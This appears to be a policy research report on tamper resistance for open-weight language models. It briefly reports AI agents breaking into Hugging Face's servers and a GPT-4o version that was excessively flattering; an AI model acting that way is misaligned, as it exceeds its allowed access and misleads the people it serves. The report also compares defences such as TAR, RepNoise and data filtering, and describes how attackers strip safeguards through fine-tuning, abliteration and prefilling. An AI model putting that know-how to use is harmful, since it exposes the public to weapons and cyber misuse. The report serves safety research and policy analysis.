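# Should researchers pursue tamper resistance for open-weight AI models?

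## What the dispute is about

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released such models, and they generally train them before release to decline dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads a model can undo that training with further training. Tamper resistance is how hard it is to remove a safeguard built into a model. Researchers have looked for ways to increase it since at least 2023, and they disagree about whether this deserves sustained work. Sceptics would rather put the effort into keeping hazardous material out of the training data, keeping the most capable models unpublished, or strengthening defences that do not depend on the model.

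### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the billions of numbers inside that function, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. These numbers store whatever the model learned in training. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or programming interface, while developers of open-weight models post the weights on a public site.

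*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most models called "open source" come without the training data or the training pipeline. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore alter the model freely but cannot repeat the training that produced it. Open weights still have considerable benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals, organisations can run it on sensitive records without sending them elsewhere, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. Open weights also help defenders. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, used open-weight models to help investigate after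 OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The guardrails on closed models had blocked the work because it looked like an attack.

Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of the usual controls fails. A content filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs, so anyone with the weights can run the model without it. Monitoring depends on requests passing through the developer's servers, and requests to a downloaded copy never do. Developers also can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. It can't do the same with its open-weight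 model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) that taking down a model's download page can still slow its spread. But deleting an original does not remove the copies that others have made. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. It also found 8,164 repackaged versions, or about 2.4 for every original, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. Most of these are in other people's accounts, and some are on other sites.

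### Safeguards and tampering

How much a model helps a would-be attacker depends on what it can produce and what it will produce when asked. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, treats the first as the upper limit of the danger and the second as what guardrails control. The main safeguards can be grouped by which of the two they affect.

In refusal training, developers train a model on examples until it declines certain requests, such as a request for instructions on releasing a poisonous gas in a crowded room. The model's knowledge of the underlying chemistry stays in its weights. Unlearning is an attempt to remove that knowledge too. A developer might take a finished model that can answer expert questions about making a virus more transmissible and train it further until its answers are no better than guesses, while trying to preserve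 its knowledge of ordinary biology.

In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents, such as specialist papers on altering viruses, before training starts, so the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with a list of key terms and, in some versions, a small classifier that rechecked the documents the list had flagged.

Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal computation that aims to remove a safeguard or recover a capability. For example, a model that declines questions about malware may stop declining after someone briefly trains it on a few such questions with full answers. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a request worded to get past the safeguards. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it threatens closed models too. Ordinary customisation can also weaken safeguards. Tse and colleagues list as an accident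 risk the finding that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally erode refusals.

Tampering is quick when refusal training is a model's only safeguard. Financial Times reporters removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, in a story that The Irish Times ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test in which Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models. Two had been deliberately stripped of their guardrails, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals. Stripping can degrade a model's general performance, though, and the effect is less certain at the largest sizes.

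A filtered model has no suppressed answer to release, so the weight holder has to add the missing subject, either by training the model further on suitable texts or by putting the information in the request. Much of the later argument is about how many resources this takes.

### How many altered models are in circulation

The most quoted figures, more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads, come from a Financial Times report. Both were supplied by the creator of the tool used to make the models, who has an interest in its popularity. The download figure also doesn't measure the number of users, since one person can download many files. NPR published a count that anyone can check on Hugging Face. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (NPR, via WXXI News, 2026) found over 6,000 models there with refusals removed by one popular technique, "abliteration", up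 from about 600 in 2024. Later in 2026, CBS News found more than 8,000 under the same search term.

These totals depend heavily on method. A search for one label misses models that carry another and counts every repackaged copy as new. 10a Labs separated originals from copies, but did so with a single pass by a language model and no human check. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, an earlier study by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), traced the links between models and reached a total of about 11,000, more than the later keyword searches. The trend is better supported than any of the totals. By 10a Labs' count, people published roughly 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

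10a Labs counted models whose makers had removed refusals. Refusal training was never designed to withstand someone who has the weights, so these figures don't show that tamper resistance has failed. Most of the models are not large either, and 41 per cent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits a laptop or a home graphics card, while the largest open releases now have trillions. The figures do show that many people want altered models, and that once one person has made one, others will copy and compress it for people who could not have made it themselves.

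### Steps, tokens and dollars

Researchers report the strength of a safeguard in several units, and much confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable. In each step of fine-tuning, the software runs a batch of text through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. The most common measure of tamper resistance is the number of steps a safeguard survives before the unwanted behaviour returns. Other measures are the number of training examples or tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and the cost in dollars.

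O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, or about 30,000 tokens a step. Another tester could run 10,000 steps at 3,000 tokens each and use only a tenth of the text. The two tests would look identical in a table that listed only steps.

Measuring resistance in examples causes similar confusion. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas outside testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred steps. The difference in units could explain some of that gap, since 500 steps with sixteen examples each use 8,000 examples. It cannot explain all of it, because Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claimed resistance to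 thousands of steps for TAR, their method of training a finished model to withstand tampering.

Dollar cost seems closer to what matters than step count, but it has problems too. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost of the 10,000 steps at about $200, or two cents a step. Casper and colleagues likewise think that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. But O'Brien and colleagues worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, and the same number of steps could cost far more on a larger model. The same amount of money can also pay for different kinds of tampering. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which less than $200 cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to roughly one per cent. That model was about ten times larger, but the money was spent on removing refusals, not on teaching the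 model a subject it had never seen.

A compute bill also leaves out the attacker's skill, failed attempts and the work of finding suitable training text, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether finding the text is a serious obstacle. Circumvention cost is a fuller measure, covering the money, compute, data and skill needed to recover a useful hazardous capability. Nobody measures usefulness directly. Most experiments on biology rely on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. A model that has regained its score on that test may or may not help someone in a laboratory.

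### Four strategies

Post-training defences, such as unlearning and TAR, are methods that a developer applies to a model it has already trained. The developer can add them without repeating pretraining, the long and expensive initial phase in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. However, the UK AI Security Institute judged in 2025 that a person could undo the existing methods in minutes with dozens of training examples.

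Data filtering requires more of the developer, who has to decide what to leave out before the training run and can't easily change that decision afterward. But Tse and colleagues argue that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned. They concede that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it.

Keeping weights closed avoids the problem and lets the developer keep monitoring use and cutting off accounts, but it gives up the benefits of openness. The closure can be temporary. In August 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations.

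Downstream defences guard the places where harm would occur, rather than changing the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and software makers can find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, including a leaked one. But they must be in place by the time models can help cause the harm, and they cover only harms that pass through a point somebody can guard.

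Researchers classify data filtering differently. O'Brien and colleagues present it as a way of building tamper-resistant safeguards. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, group it with new training techniques as a means of making models tamper-resistant, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places the curation of training data under the same goal. Casper and colleagues give it a category separate from "tamper-resistant training", as do Tse and colleagues, so in their usage someone can favour filtering and oppose tamper resistance. This report uses "tamper resistance" for the property, whichever method produces it, and refers to each method by its own name, so an argument against post-training defences does not automatically count against data filtering.

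### The question

Almost no one in this debate claims that safeguards in published weights can last forever. Casper and colleagues want more research on such safeguards, but they accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any of them, and that the realistic aim is to make removing them "sufficiently onerous". *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that this difficulty has a limit, because an attacker will never spend more to break a safeguard than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch.

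The dispute is about how much delay or expense is worth imposing, and on which attackers. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like a model developer's own. A cost of a few thousand dollars might stop many in the lower tiers but would not deter the top one. A professional team can also remove a model's safeguards and post the result, which an ordinary user can then run without any skill. People already publish models with refusals removed. It is less clear that anyone would publish a model with a recovered weapons capability, because a person planning an attack has little reason to share the tool.

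In principle a developer could use all four strategies, and Tse and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute both recommend combining measures. But researchers' time and funders' money are limited, and informed people disagree about how to use them. The institute's technical staff named data curation and audits with full access to the model as two of the most important techniques. *Guardrails Under Test* ranks refusals that can't be removed without ruining the model among the most valuable unsolved problems in AI safety, and finds that almost no one is funding work on them at scale. The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls the outlook for safeguards as a way of reducing biological risk "quite grim" unless their strength grows with model size. Since anyone who holds the weights and has enough resources will eventually defeat the safeguards, the question is which of the four strategies would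 most reduce serious misuse with the next year of a researcher's work or the next grant.

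## The case for tamper resistance as partial protection

Developers lose control of open weights once they release them, so *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for protection methods, focuses on defences that developers add before release. Supporters of tamper resistance argue that even an incomplete defence of this kind would stop many people from misusing models, keep others from removing safeguards by accident, and give other defences time to improve.

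### From self-destructing models to RepNoise

Researchers first made this argument for language models when no open model could do much harm. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the existing ways of limiting misuse and found that each one failed once the weights were public. Export controls on chips hinder people who want to train a large model, but adapting a finished one takes little hardware. Licences bind only people who respect them or whom a court can reach. Restricting access fails if one approved user leaks the weights, as later happened with Meta's first Llama model. The paper concluded that a last line of defence needed to be built into the weights themselves.

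"Self-Destructing Models" proposes making a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary would do just as well to start from scratch. A developer can do this by making the adversary collect more data or use more computing power. The paper's experiment tested only data, using a very small language model called BERT-tiny and a collection of professional biographies. The goal was to keep the model good at recognising a person's profession while making it useless for recognising gender, a task that stood in for a government's use of software to identify members of a minority. Before release, the training procedure repeatedly simulated an adversary's fine-tuning and adjusted the starting weights so that the simulated attempt went badly.

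Adversaries who fine-tuned the protected model to recognise gender did about as well as if they had started from random weights, even with 50 attempts to find the best settings. A simpler method, which removed information about gender without rehearsing the attack, had no apparent effect once fine-tuning began. Rehearsing 16 steps of the attack was enough to hold off adversaries who took up to 1,000. Henderson and colleagues called the rehearsal method one more layer of protection and warned that people might place too much confidence in it.

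Two years later, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions that a good defence should meet:

- **Resistance:** harmful fine-tuning fails, or takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
- **Stability:** the model remains about as good at harmless tasks as before.
- **Generalisation:** the defence works against harmful data that the defender never saw.
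- **Trainability:** people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes at about the usual speed.

Rosati and colleagues define a strong and a weak form of resistance. Under strong resistance, the model never becomes harmful, however long the attacker trains it. Weak resistance only has to last until the attacker's budget runs out, and the case for partial protection relies on this form. The researchers assume that most attackers can't afford to train a capable model from scratch, but they don't estimate how much attackers can afford below that level.

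*Representation Noising* (2024), from the same group, proposed RepNoise, a method meant to meet all four conditions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which fine-tuning added only a thin "wrapper" over an ability, and removing the wrapper restored the old behaviour. RepNoise tries to remove the underlying ability. It trains the model to do badly at producing harmful text while keeping its performance on harmless text, and it pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text toward random noise, so later fine-tuning has less to build on.

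Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with answers. An automatic classifier's harmfulness score for the undefended model's replies rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the protected model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. They claimed this protection only against attacks that used the same kind of data as the defender. It also did not carry over well to a different test, in which the TAR team fine-tuned a RepNoise model and then tried jailbreaks on it. The jailbreaks succeeded 74.5 per cent of the time, about the same as the 72.5 per cent for a newer Llama model with ordinary refusal training.

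### How TAR works

TAR applies Henderson and colleagues' idea of simulating the attack during training to a modern chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who can change the weights in any way but can fine-tune for only about 500 steps. It does not consider attackers who could pay a large part of the original training cost.

The method starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training, which doesn't need to resist tampering. The developer then runs a second stage of training, which took 750 rounds in the experiments on hazardous knowledge. Each round simulates several attacks on the current model, each a fine-tuning run of 64 steps, and measures how well the safeguard survives. It then adjusts the model's pre-attack weights to make similar attacks less effective. Over many rounds, the weights reach a point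 from which fine-tuning makes little progress.

Each adjustment tries to reduce a total made up of two penalties:

total = a × (penalty for what the model recovers after a simulated attack) + b × (penalty for lost ordinary ability)

The numbers a and b set the weight of each penalty. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1. The second penalty grows when the model predicts ordinary text less well, or when its internal activity on that text drifts from what it was before this stage. Without this penalty, training could lower the first one by ruining the model.

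The choice of the first penalty mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had trained their model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible. When the TAR team tried this, the model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. They got better results by training the model to be as uncertain as possible after an attack, spreading its predictions evenly over the possible next words. The simulated attacker then made poor progress throughout the run. It may be infeasible to calculate exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 further steps, so the TAR team treated each attack as a fixed change added to the weights, which makes the rehearsal approximate.

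They then attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, mostly 500 steps long. They varied the data, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and other settings, and some attacks used data that TAR's training did not include. The table gives average scores in per cent. The hazard scores come from WMDP, on which random guessing scores 25%. RMU is an existing unlearning method. General ability is the score on a broad test of academic subjects, excluding those close to the hazard.

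| Subject | Hazard score, no defence | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General ability, no defence | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Biosecurity is the most informative row because the undefended model scored much higher there than in the other two subjects. Attackers recovered most of the knowledge RMU had hidden and little of what TAR had. But TAR lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects. The drop on the biosecurity model was 12.6 points, about 30 per cent of the undefended model's margin over guessing. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety acknowledged this loss when he presented *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight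 LLMs* in October 2024, and said it was "crazy and surprising" that the method worked at all on large language models.

TAR protected refusals less well. After five kinds of fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded on average 63.9 per cent of the time, against 72.5 per cent for the model with ordinary refusal training. The protected model's score for conversational ability also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3.

An attacker who tries a single method without knowing much about it can expect roughly the average result in the table, but a skilled attacker will look for the method that works best. TAR's resistance was uneven against learning rates outside the range used in its training and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters. The second weakness matters for the case for partial protection because parameter-efficient fine-tuning is cheap and runs on modest hardware,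 so a person with little money would probably try it first.

Tamirisa and colleagues scaled back their main claim. Their paper first appeared on 1 August 2024, and in an early abstract they wrote that their method, TAR, withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they changed this to hundreds, which fits their default test of 500 steps, and wrote that progress "is possible". They still call tamper resistance a "tractable" problem in the body of the paper. In October 2024, they reported on the project's code page that some of the data meant to preserve ordinary ability had been contaminated, and released a retrained biosecurity model. They did not link this to the change in the abstract. Later testers broke TAR in far fewer steps than either figure suggests.

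### Accidents and attackers

The value of a partial safeguard depends on whether anyone is trying to defeat it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "safety regime", with no motivated attacker, from a "security regime", where motivated attackers have varying skill and money. In the safety regime, resistance to fine-tuning prevents accidental misuse and strengthens guardrails, which may also help developers avoid liability.

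In the safety regime, tamper resistance can be useful even if it stops no attacker. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on its own discharge letters, which would normally weaken the model's refusals as a side effect. A safeguard that survives this training has worked, even if an expert could remove it in an afternoon. SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, rescales parts of the weights so that the model's answers stay the same but training has to proceed in much smaller steps. They prove that this slows ordinary fine-tuning, although an attacker with enough knowledge can restore the speed.

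SpecDef slows harmless training as well, so the hospital would want to remove it too. Rosati and colleagues anticipated this in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). They treated trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected, but they expected that people with no bad intentions would press to undo a defence that blocked harmless training. An attacker could then use the tools those people made. TAR creates a similar problem because it reduces the model's general ability for every user, while most users would never notice the protection. The case for tamper resistance is therefore strongest in the safety regime, but only if the safeguard has very little effect on ordinary users. RepNoise comes closer to this, since Rosati and colleagues report that it preserved general capability and left the model trainable on harmless tasks.

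Liability gives developers a reason to adopt tamper resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues note that AI developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and may breach it if malicious actors can easily adapt their models to cause critical harm. Making tampering harder helps a developer argue that it took care, even if the safeguard wouldn't stop a determined attacker. But this doesn't show that the public is safer, because a safeguard could satisfy a court and still fail against the people most likely to cause a disaster.

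### Stopping most attackers

Supporters of tamper resistance as a security measure argue that most potential misusers have little skill or money, so a modest obstacle would stop most of them. This argument can hold even if determined attackers succeed, but only if the people who would be stopped account for a large share of the expected harm.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 amateurs each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster with an unprotected model, and five professionals each have a 10 per cent chance. The expected number of disasters is 1 from the amateurs and 0.5 from the professionals. A safeguard that stops nine amateurs in ten and no professionals cuts the total from 1.5 to 0.6, a reduction of 60 per cent. If each amateur's chance is only 0.01 per cent, the same safeguard cuts the total from 0.6 to 0.51, or 15 per cent. Amateurs outnumber professionals 200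 to one in both cases, so knowing that most misusers are unskilled is not enough to tell how much a safeguard helps. That also depends on how much the model raises an unskilled person's chance of success, which none of the papers proposing these defences measures.

The premise also fails if the amateurs can get around the obstacle. One skilled person can publish an unlocked copy for everyone else, a problem discussed under the argument from falling costs. Amateurs can also switch models. Henderson and colleagues used this point against access controls, arguing that malicious users will turn to an equally capable open model if one exists. It applies equally to their own self-destructing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, give an example in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article in the publication Transformer. OpenAI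 delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run further safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

A safeguard on one model does the most good when that model is clearly the most capable one available, or when the developers of rival models protect theirs too. The case for tamper resistance is therefore partly about shared standards. If only one developer used TAR and accepted the resulting loss of capability, its product would be worse, and people who wanted to misuse it could use another model instead.

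### Buying time

Henderson and colleagues wanted a model to stay harmless for as long as possible, even after an adversary has its weights. A temporary safeguard could allow time for other protections. Özcan and colleagues want stronger cybersecurity standards for power grids and nuclear plants, and more rigorous screening of DNA orders. A safeguard that lasted two years could protect against misuse while these measures are put in place.

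The premise that tamper resistance delays the danger is the most demanding, because it requires even capable attackers to fail for a while, whereas a safeguard could stop amateurs even if a few experts broke it on the first day. The training run itself adds little delay. The Effective Altruism Forum essay uses a rough price of two cents a step for a model of about this size, so the 500 steps in TAR's default test would cost about $10. A useful delay would have to come from the time it takes someone to find a method that works. Once someone has published such a method, every existing copy of the model is exposed to it.

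Henderson and colleagues expected a back-and-forth in which adversaries learn to overcome some techniques. Once weights are published, the developer can only protect the next model better, while attackers can try new methods on the old one for as long as it is useful. The delay therefore lasts only until the first successful attack, and nobody can know at release how long that will be. Delay still has some value, because an old model becomes less dangerous relative to what other defences can handle. But this is a reason to build those defences quickly, and the safeguard does nothing to speed them up.

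### Adding layers

Supporters usually propose tamper resistance as one of several defences. Rosati and colleagues called for "defense-in-depth" in 2024, and Özcan and colleagues write that stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and standards for release have to reinforce one another. Each layer is meant to stop some attackers whom the others miss, so that no layer has to stop a determined attacker alone.

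How much protection a second layer adds depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a safeguard in the weights and a screen on DNA orders each stop nine attackers in ten. If their failures are independent, only one attacker in a hundred gets past both. If the attackers who can beat one can always beat the other, one in ten still gets through, and the second layer adds nothing.

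O'Brien and colleagues combined two layers of protection in the same model, data filtering and circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking is a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce hazardous content. The combination did better than filtering alone against attackers who put examples of the hazardous material in the prompt, and against attackers who manipulated the model's internal activity as it ran. Against fine-tuning, however, they found at most a slight improvement. Fine-tuning is the attack that matters most for open weights, and it can change every safeguard stored in the weights at the same time. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* raises a similar concern, that defences of this type may share common limits against attackers who adapt to them. The argument for layering is therefore stronger for combining a safeguard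 in the weights with defences elsewhere, such as DNA screening, than for putting several safeguards in the same weights.

### Keeping a small part protected

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "partially protected" release, meant to avoid the weaknesses of ordinary weight-based safeguards. Users can train almost all of the weights, but the developer hardens a small component that matters for safety, for instance by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computation.

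The protected component sits at the end of the model and barely changes its answers. It acts during training, which corrects a model by sending an error signal backward through its layers. If a training example produces internal activity like that of known harmful examples, the component blocks the signal, so the earlier layers learn nothing from that example. Signals from other examples pass through normally, so users can still adapt the model.

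Harmful fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with from 1 to 74 per cent on one test and from 3.5 to 78 per cent on another. With the component in place, both rates stayed at their starting levels, as they did for all six combinations of model and dataset. On the hardest dataset, though, the component also blocked 21 per cent of safe examples for one model and 31 per cent for the other. Someone adapting the model for a legitimate purpose could lose nearly a third of their training data without knowing why.

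The tests are also much easier than the situation the method is meant for. On two of the three datasets, the attacker trained on the same 100 harmful examples that the defenders had used to build the component. On the third, the defenders had used all of the attacker's examples either to build the component or to set its threshold. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker with one graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples, and they exclude anyone who deletes, bypasses or retrains the protected component. They argue that doing so would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, but they discuss how to ensure this only in theory and do not test it. Since a weight holder has the whole model, their argument depends mostly on excluding these attackers. The proposal could prevent accidents and stop people who only use standard tools. Before anyone relies on it to stop a determined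 attacker, independent researchers would need to test how hard the component is to remove.

### Whether it is too early to judge

Özcan and colleagues accept that critics have found existing methods either damaging to useful abilities or easy to circumvent, but they think it is "far too early to dismiss their efficacy" and want developers to invest more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, similarly calls safeguards built into the model promising but early-stage and technically demanding. It asks developers who publish weights to treat research on these safeguards as part of their responsibility.

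Their point about timing has some force. Researchers have worked on tamper resistance for large language models only since about 2024, and TAR considerably outperformed the methods it was compared with in its own tests. A field this young may still find better methods, and researchers won't learn whether it can if they give up now. But the field's youth, though a reason to keep experimenting, is little evidence that the experiments will succeed. The argument would be more persuasive if newer defences were withstanding stronger attacks than older ones did, but the papers above do not show this. RepNoise was tested against up to 10,000 harmful examples in 2024, while the partially protected models of 2026 were tested against about 100. The two methods work differently and the numbers aren't directly comparable, but supporters who want sustained funding would need to show, in tests they did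 not design, that attackers need increasing resources to break the defences.

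## How tamper-resistant methods fare in independent tests

Most of the encouraging figures for tamper resistance come from the people who invented the methods. They choose which attacks to try, and they know best the attacks they designed their methods to withstand. Since late 2024, other researchers have tested the methods with attacks they chose themselves, and sceptics rely on those results more than on any other evidence.

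### From thousands of examples to hundreds of steps

The independent tests begin with *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues published in December 2024, four months after TAR appeared. Peter Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models in 2022, was a co-author. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that a safeguard that holds against one form of tampering can fail against another, sometimes only because the attacker changed a setting. They also conclude that methods that survive repeated fine-tuning usually make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

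Casper and colleagues, citing thirteen papers, find that outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred fine-tuning steps. Ordinary refusal training and unlearning failed within dozens of steps. Dan Hendrycks, one of TAR's authors, also signed the summary, so sceptics are not the only ones who accept the limit of several hundred steps.

### How quickly hazardous biology returns

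Rosati and colleagues made the most direct comparison in the 2026 paper that introduced SpecDef. They tested nine versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different post-training defence, and fine-tuned every version at five settings, from gentle to aggressive. They counted the steps until the model scored above 60 per cent on WMDP-bio, where guessing scores 25 per cent, and stopped after about 510 steps. The table gives averages over three runs. ELM, RMU, GradDiff and the NPO family are all unlearning methods.

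| Defence | Score before attack (%) | Steps to pass 60%, gentlest setting | Steps to pass 60%, other four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 | 10–30 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 20–33 |
| Circuit-breaking | 25.1 | 300 | 23–33 |
| RMU | 25.9 | Not reached | 23–40 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Not reached | 30–40 |
| NPO (three versions) | 27.5–33.7 | Not reached | 30–73 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | Not reached | 50–223 |
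| TAR | 29.0 | Not reached | 66–126 |

TAR and GradDiff lasted longest, though GradDiff's runs varied so widely that its averages mean little. At the gentlest attack setting, TAR's score was still 31 per cent after 510 steps, much as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported for their own attacks. At each of the other four settings, it passed 60 per cent within 126 steps. The original and independent results can therefore both be accurate, because the outcome depends on which setting the attacker chooses.

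The undefended model started at 48 per cent, below the 60 per cent line, so some of the rise may come from models learning the test's subject matter rather than recovering hidden knowledge. It is fairer to compare each defence with the undefended model, and on that basis TAR made the attacker take roughly three to seven times as many steps. Rosati and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome, because their method, SpecDef, competes with every other method in the table. RepNoise was their own earlier work, so its row is not an independent test.

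### TamperBench

Unlike WMDP-bio, which measures what a model knows, *TamperBench* measures refusals and how harmful an attacker can make a model while keeping it useful. It tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families against nine kinds of tampering, which ranged from fine-tuning on harmless data to interfering with a model's internal activity as it runs. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 variations, and the team kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. An automatic grader then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

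All 21 models ended above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. TamperBench used the weights that each defence's developers had released, so poor replication can't explain the results. The undefended version reached 0.88 under its worst attack. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal activity on harmful and harmless text apart, reached 0.87. TAR did better at 0.76, but before any attack it scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 45 per cent for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. LAT, which Stephen Casper of the TamperBench team worked on, showed no clear benefit either.

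The team then built seven defences into three models of about 8 billion parameters, using the settings their inventors recommended. None came out well:

- **TAR** lowered average harmfulness after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.
- **Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD** finished within 0.04 of the undefended model on both of the chat models.
- **CTRL and T-Vaccine** cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38 and 46 per cent to between 7 and 9, and average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70.

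Ranking these methods means weighing resistance to tampering against damage to the model, and TAR comes first only if its users will accept a much weaker model. On refusals, outside testers have judged TAR no more harshly than its inventors, Tamirisa and colleagues, who also reported only a modest gain. The two groups disagree widely on hazardous knowledge, where the inventors' claims were strongest.

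### Attacks that need no training

TAR was designed to resist attackers who train the model. So was SEAM, a 2025 defence meant to make any training toward harm also degrade the model's general ability. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) questioned whether attackers need to train the model at all. They argued that a pretrained model already contains a good deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to get past its refusals. They tried two simple techniques that involve no training: abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals, and prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a compliant reply for the model to continue.

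The tests used three standard sets of harmful requests and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With SEAM, the model gave harmful replies to at most 2 per cent of requests before abliteration and between 73 and 96 per cent after it. With TAR, the rates after abliteration were lower, at 26, 62 and 33 per cent on the three sets. Prefilling alone raised the rate by at most nine percentage points.

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as attack success rates of 16 to 96 per cent, against less than 10 per cent under the safeguard alone. Their data are somewhat less tidy. The TAR model answered 29 per cent of one set of requests harmfully before anyone attacked it. Their conclusion puts the top of the range at 97 per cent, which only the unprotected model reached in the main comparison. They also give two different rates for abliterating TAR on two of the three sets (62 and 68 per cent on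 one, 33 and 77 on the other). On the third set, the rate was 26 per cent in the main comparison but 83 per cent in a later experiment on the same model with a different set-up.

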